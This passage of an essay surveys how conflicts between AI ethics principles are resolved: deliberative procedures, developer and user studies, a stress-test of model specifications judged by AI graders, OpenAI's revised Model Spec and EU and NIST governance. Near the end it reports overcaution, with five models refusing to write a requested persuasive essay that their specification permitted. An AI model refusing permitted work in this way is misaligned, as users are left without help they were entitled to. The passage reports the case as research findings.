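The scoring approach has the same problem as cost-benefit analysis, because someone has to express a commitment like equality as a number. The medical approach has six conditions. There must be a stronger justification for the favoured value, a realistic chance of achieving the purpose, and no morally preferable alternative. The infringement must be as small as possible, its bad effects must be minimised, and those affected must be treated impartially. The condition about alternatives in effect checks for false dilemmas. Sanderson and colleagues concede that two teams could apply all six conditions and still decide differently. They recommend looking for tensions at the start of a project, setting priorities by one or more of the five approaches, and recording the reasons.

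In *A Rossian Method for Applying Principles in AI*, Andes, Lau and colleagues (2024) return to W. D. Ross's idea of duties that can be overridden, which already underlies much of the medical approach. They also want to separate explicability from accountability, so that each is easier to apply. Ross's approach explains how a principle can be overridden in one case and remain valid, but weighing principles still requires judgement.

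Nyrup turns from what people decide to how they decide it. He borrows the "accountability for reasonableness" model, which Norman Daniels and James Sabin developed for rationing health care. The model requires decision-makers to publish their reasons, rely on reasons that fair-minded people would accept as relevant, and allow appeals. It also requires some form of regulation to enforce these conditions. The aim is a decision that people can accept as legitimate even if they think it is wrong, as with a fair trial that acquits someone they believe guilty.

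His example is the dispute over contact-tracing apps during the Covid-19 pandemic, when some governments wanted central databases and security experts feared for privacy. Individual consent couldn't settle this, because the apps only work if enough people use them. A simple majority vote could ignore groups with good reasons to fear surveillance. His approach is probably the best answer to the complaint that the tension method has no rule for settling conflicts, because it sets out what a fair decision process requires and how to handle persistent disagreement, which may include a vote. Someone still needs the power to enforce those requirements. Yilma (2025), in *From Principles to Process*, warns that such efforts can fade. Campaigns for internet bills of rights surged after the Snowden revelations of 2013 and then lost momentum, and Yilma wants AI principles to have a lasting institutional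 process behind them.

All these procedures assume that people can spot a tension. In *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, Prégent and Grinbaum (2026) present a framework meant to teach this as the last of four skills. Trainees identify the ethical issues in a project, match them to standard requirements, choose practical measures, and then look for tensions. They tried the framework in eleven sessions with about 430 people, including engineers, students, policymakers and members of research ethics committees.

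Participants often struggled to put tensions into words. The trainers found it helpful to leave tensions until after the detailed analysis and to limit each group to about eight measures, because people who could pick dozens saw no need to choose. Participants' backgrounds also affected what they noticed. Lawyers went quickly to privacy and discrimination, while engineers began with technical robustness. Participants could conclude that a system should be abandoned, but they had to explain why the available measures wouldn't be enough, which put the burden of proof on those who wanted to stop. The trainers recorded only informal impressions and didn't measure learning, so the pilots can't show whether the training works.

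## What later studies and governance documents show

Whittlestone and colleagues supported their argument with a handful of cases, several of them hypothetical. *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues, 2023) examines how developers handle ethical principles in real projects. The researchers interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, between February and April 2021. They sent each participant a summary of the Australian government's eight voluntary AI principles, then asked which three or four mattered most in their work and how they had dealt with them. Reliability and safety came up in 19 interviews, transparency and explainability in 18, and privacy in 17, but fairness in only 10.

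The participants described many conflicts. Removing personal details from data, or adding random noise to protect individuals, can make a model less useful, which one participant called "the real challenge that we are always dealing with". Another had sometimes chosen a model that performed slightly worse because its predictions were easier to explain. Some conflicts were less familiar. Finding out who was responsible for a failure may require information that the parties want to keep private. A medical team may have to limit its data to one ethnic group to get a system working at all, which is hard to reconcile with fairness.

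Some of these conflicts were avoidable. One participant described genetics software that splits data across many machines, so that research institutions can collaborate without handing over their data. The developers split the work because it was faster, but this also protected privacy. Whittlestone and colleagues would call the apparent conflict a false dilemma. Another participant chose to work only on data that raised no privacy concerns, which is easier for the developer but doesn't help with problems that need sensitive data.

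The participants also meant different things by fairness. One meant training a model on diverse data. Another meant removing identifying details, but also thought that the people who bear a system's burdens should get its benefits. A third wanted a loan system to treat every population the same, but thought medical researchers had to exclude some groups at first to find a signal. The interviews show that such conflicts occur in ordinary projects, but they can't show how common the conflicts are in AI companies, because all 21 participants worked for one public research agency and had a list of principles in front of them.

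### Disagreement among people with the same goal

For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who work on AI systems against human trafficking. The participants came from law enforcement, companies, research and organisations that support survivors. They shared an ethical purpose and used the same words, such as "privacy" and "harm", but drew very different conclusions from them.

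One participant helped to build a chatbot for people who might be victims of exploitation. The team assumed that an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder. Traceable data would endanger such a user, so the chatbot has no accounts, doesn't collect internet addresses, and resets after two hours of inactivity. A participant who gathers intelligence from the dark web took the opposite view, since traceable data helps to find people who are being exploited. This investigator took privacy to mean securing the data already collected, and held that stopping exploitation overrode any right to privacy.

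Where they worked doesn't fully explain the difference. A third participant also built tools for police and border agencies, but thought that a system was much riskier if it identified individuals, and that human rights justified the resulting limits on investigations. Do-Ngoc and Carmel suggest that this participant's academic training and experience in several professions may have mattered.

Two findings pose problems for the proposal to study tensions. First, people can't classify a conflict they don't notice, and one investigator, asked whether demographic indicators could lead to racial profiling, had nothing to add. Second, other participants saw a problem but couldn't act on it. A researcher developing a tool to assess the risk of forced labour wanted to work closely with the people it would affect, but had no money, contacts or mandate to do so. A participant from a commercial firm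 said that revenue had to come first, which fits Mittelstadt's view that institutions matter more than the wording of principles.

Do-Ngoc and Carmel object to the common idea of a "gap" between principles and practice, because it suggests that the principles had a settled meaning and that someone then failed to carry them out. Their interviews support this objection, but the evidence is limited to what 14 people reported about their own work, and none of them took part as a survivor or an affected worker.

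### How users rank the principles

In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested something close to Whittlestone and colleagues' suggestion that more individualist cultures care more about privacy. They ran a choice experiment with 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. Each participant imagined a medical diagnosis, a loan application or a course of study, and chose eleven times between two AI systems. Each system's description listed four of the eleven principles that Jobin and colleagues had identified, in plain wording such as "designed to be fair in operation".

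Privacy was the most popular principle overall, followed by justice and fairness, then transparency. Sustainability and solidarity came last. Replacing solidarity with privacy in a system's description raised the odds that people would choose the system by about 25%. In the United States, Germany and Australia, privacy ranked first or nearly tied for first. In China it ranked fifth, behind fairness, transparency, responsibility and trust. Priorities also varied by situation, with avoiding harm gaining importance in medicine and fairness coming first for loans.

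This is decent evidence that people in different countries weigh principles differently, and the result for China is what Whittlestone and colleagues would have predicted. But nearly all the preferences were weaker in China, and the statistical test Carroll and colleagues used doesn't show whether people there valued the principles differently or chose less consistently, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the differences.

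Differences within countries may matter more than differences between them. When Carroll and colleagues grouped participants by their choices, the largest group, 47%, had no clear preference for any principle except responsibility. Another 13% cared about privacy far more than anything else, and 8% put avoiding harm first. The basic model with all eleven principles predicted people's choices only slightly better than chance.

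Carroll and colleagues want designers to use such preferences to make products that people will adopt. This commercial use is quite different from the public deliberation that Whittlestone and colleagues favour. Participants saw short labels and never had to consider what someone else would lose for the sake of a system's privacy. The survey therefore measures first reactions, which a group might revise after deliberating.

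### Setting a model's principles against each other

AI developers now write principles for their models as well as for their staff. A *model specification*, also called a constitution, is a developer's written description of how its AI model should behave. Developers use these documents, which are far more detailed than the lists of 2017 and 2018, in training. If more detail were enough to prevent conflicts, a model specification should contain few.

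Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, looked for conflicts between values. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. Language models then wrote requests in which an answer had to favour one value over the other, along with versions in which the user already leaned one way. This produced over 410,000 scenarios. In one, a user wants a paragraph for the board promising that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats.

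The researchers gave the scenarios to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each of the two values. The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the twelve scores, using the value with the larger deviation, and counted 1.5 or more as high disagreement.

They then checked answers from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's April 2025 specification, which they considered the only detailed one publicly available. Three AI judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, read the specification and decided by majority whether each answer complied. The table gives the share of scenarios, out of 1,000 of each kind, in which the judges flagged answers as breaches or unclear cases.

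| Scenarios | At least one model flagged | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

If five models give very different answers and the judges fault all of them, there may be no answer that complies. The judges faulted all five answers in 9.7% of the scenarios where OpenAI's models disagreed most.

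One contradiction involved the instruction to "assume best intentions". Users sometimes ask for information that could be dangerous but also has legitimate uses in research. A model may break the safety rules by answering, but if it refuses, it fails to assume good intentions. Zhang and colleagues call this a logical inconsistency, but they also trace it to risks that the specification didn't list. If they are right, OpenAI could remove at least some of these conflicts with a clearer rule, so they are closer to dilemmas in practice than to true dilemmas.

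The other complaints in the Cambridge paper also have counterparts here. When a user asked how to build tools for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun. Some offered safer advice and others offered nothing, yet the judges passed them all, so the specification was too general to separate a good answer from a poor one. The judges disagreed over interpretation when a parent wanted a home-school science course without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's judge accepted the course because nothing in it was false, while Anthropic's judge classed it as inaccurate because it left out established science.

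#### How far to trust the judges

The three judges had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42. Kappa measures how much judges agree beyond chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On average, each pair of judges agreed on about 72% of the answers. But they flagged about 40% of answers overall, and judges who flagged at random at that rate would agree 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of the time. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance: (0.72 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 0.42.

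Because the judges agree only modestly, the results are sensitive to the voting rule. In the scenarios with the most disagreement, the share in which all five models failed rises from 9.7% to 49.4% if one judge's objection is enough to count as a failure. Zhang and colleagues take the disagreement between judges as a sign that the specification is ambiguous. They checked the cases and found that most of the disagreements came from different readings of the text. But the judges may also all miss the same problems, and no human has checked for this.

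The scenarios were also built to create conflict, so the 1.1% figure doesn't estimate how often conflicts occur in ordinary use. A failure shared by several models can also come from training. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the specification told them to present any point of view. The models may have learned something different from what OpenAI wrote. The test is good at finding passages that need work, but much weaker at measuring how bad the specification was.

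### OpenAI's new order of values

OpenAI has since rewritten its Model Spec and dropped much of the detailed guidance on style. The version of 29 October 2026 is based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. The company calls faithfulness to human intent "the foundation of this approach", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

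The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that few people would object to the five values, but that they often conflict. The order of the list doesn't settle every conflict. OpenAI mostly relies on a chain of command, which ranks instructions by who gave them and how firmly. Only the specification itself can set rules at the top level. Developers can direct a model within OpenAI's limits, and users within the developers' limits. Users can explicitly override some principles, and the weakest guidelines can be overridden even without an explicit request.

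A chain of command determines whose instruction takes priority, but it is less helpful when two principles at the same level conflict. OpenAI describes a procedure for one such conflict, between following instructions too literally, which makes a model less useful, and deciding what people "really" want, which takes the decision away from them. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they might regret it, but must not treat its prediction as the user's decision.

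Mowshowitz thinks many of the new examples teach little about hard cases because several considerations already support their answers. This is a serious weakness if Whittlestone and colleagues are right that people learn what principles mean by working through conflicts. OpenAI has also gone partly against their advice by moving from detailed rules towards general values. That may work better for a model that can reason about a value than for an engineer with a checklist, but the disagreement between the three AI judges is a reason for caution. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that the company also admits the models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

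### What public bodies do about conflicts

The Cambridge paper appeared between the draft and final versions of the ethics guidelines by the European Commission's expert group on AI, published in December 2018 and April 2019. In the draft, the group acknowledged that principles could conflict when considered from an individual's point of view and then from society's. It offered no set method for resolving such conflicts and suggested going back to the rights in the EU's treaties and charter.

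In the final guidelines, which go further, the group gave the example of predictive policing, which may reduce crime but requires surveillance that restricts people's freedom. It called for accountable public deliberation about such conflicts, and asked developers to identify the values at stake, give reasons for any trade-off and document it. It said that if no trade-off is ethically acceptable, developers should not go ahead with the system in that form. The group also held that some rights, such as human dignity, can't be balanced against anything else.

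This is very close to what Whittlestone and colleagues recommended, but the dates alone don't show that their work influenced it. The group had already recognised the problem in December, and it received hundreds of comments on the draft.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took a similar position in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023. The framework warns that organisations may have to choose between accuracy and interpretability, or between interpretability and privacy. It says measurement can reveal a trade-off but can't resolve it, because the answer depends on the values at stake in each setting. NIST leaves the choice to organisations, but asks them to make it openly and in a way they can justify.

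The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains no general ranking of values. Providers of high-risk systems must strike an appropriate balance when they implement the Act's requirements, and their technical documentation must record the trade-offs they made to comply. But the legislators settled some conflicts themselves. For example, the Act addresses a conflict between privacy and fairness by allowing providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data in exceptional cases, under strict safeguards, to detect and correct bias. The Act also bans some uses of AI outright, so companies don't decide the trade-offs for those uses.

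The two voluntary documents mostly prescribe a procedure, while the Act combines a procedure with a few substantive answers. Those answers are binding, unlike the weapons pledge that Google dropped.

### What can be traced to the Cambridge paper

The strongest evidence that the report influenced an organisation is an explicit statement that it did. The best candidate is the Ada Lovelace Institute, because the Nuffield Foundation commissioned the roadmap report to inform the institute's strategy. This shows why the foundation wanted the report, but it doesn't show that the institute changed its plans as a result. The institute later brought together 50 members of the public to deliberate about biometric technology. This fits the report's recommendations, but many others also advocated public deliberation.

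In *The Tension Between Openness and Prudence in Responsible AI Research* (2019), Whittlestone and Aviv Ovadya applied the approach to a conflict between two principles of the Montréal Declaration. Researchers value open publication, but some published work could help people to cause harm. Whittlestone and Ovadya explored how different beliefs and values lead people to different views on what to publish. Their paper shows that the approach can be used to organise a real dispute, but it is hardly independent uptake, since Whittlestone co-wrote both papers.

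Writers on the ethics of military AI, a field with especially hard trade-offs, also cite the paper, but these citations aren't evidence that it changed any defence ministry's decisions.

The remaining documents agree with the paper but don't show that it influenced them. The AI Act's preamble names the European expert group's guidelines as a source of principles, but there is no documented link between the Cambridge paper and those guidelines. NIST reached a similar view of trade-offs without crediting the paper. Zhang and colleagues found conflicts, vague wording and rival interpretations in OpenAI's specification, but they don't cite the paper either. Carroll and colleagues repeat the complaints that lists of principles leave tensions unresolved and don't guide action, but credit them to Mittelstadt and to a 2023 article by Zhou and Chen.
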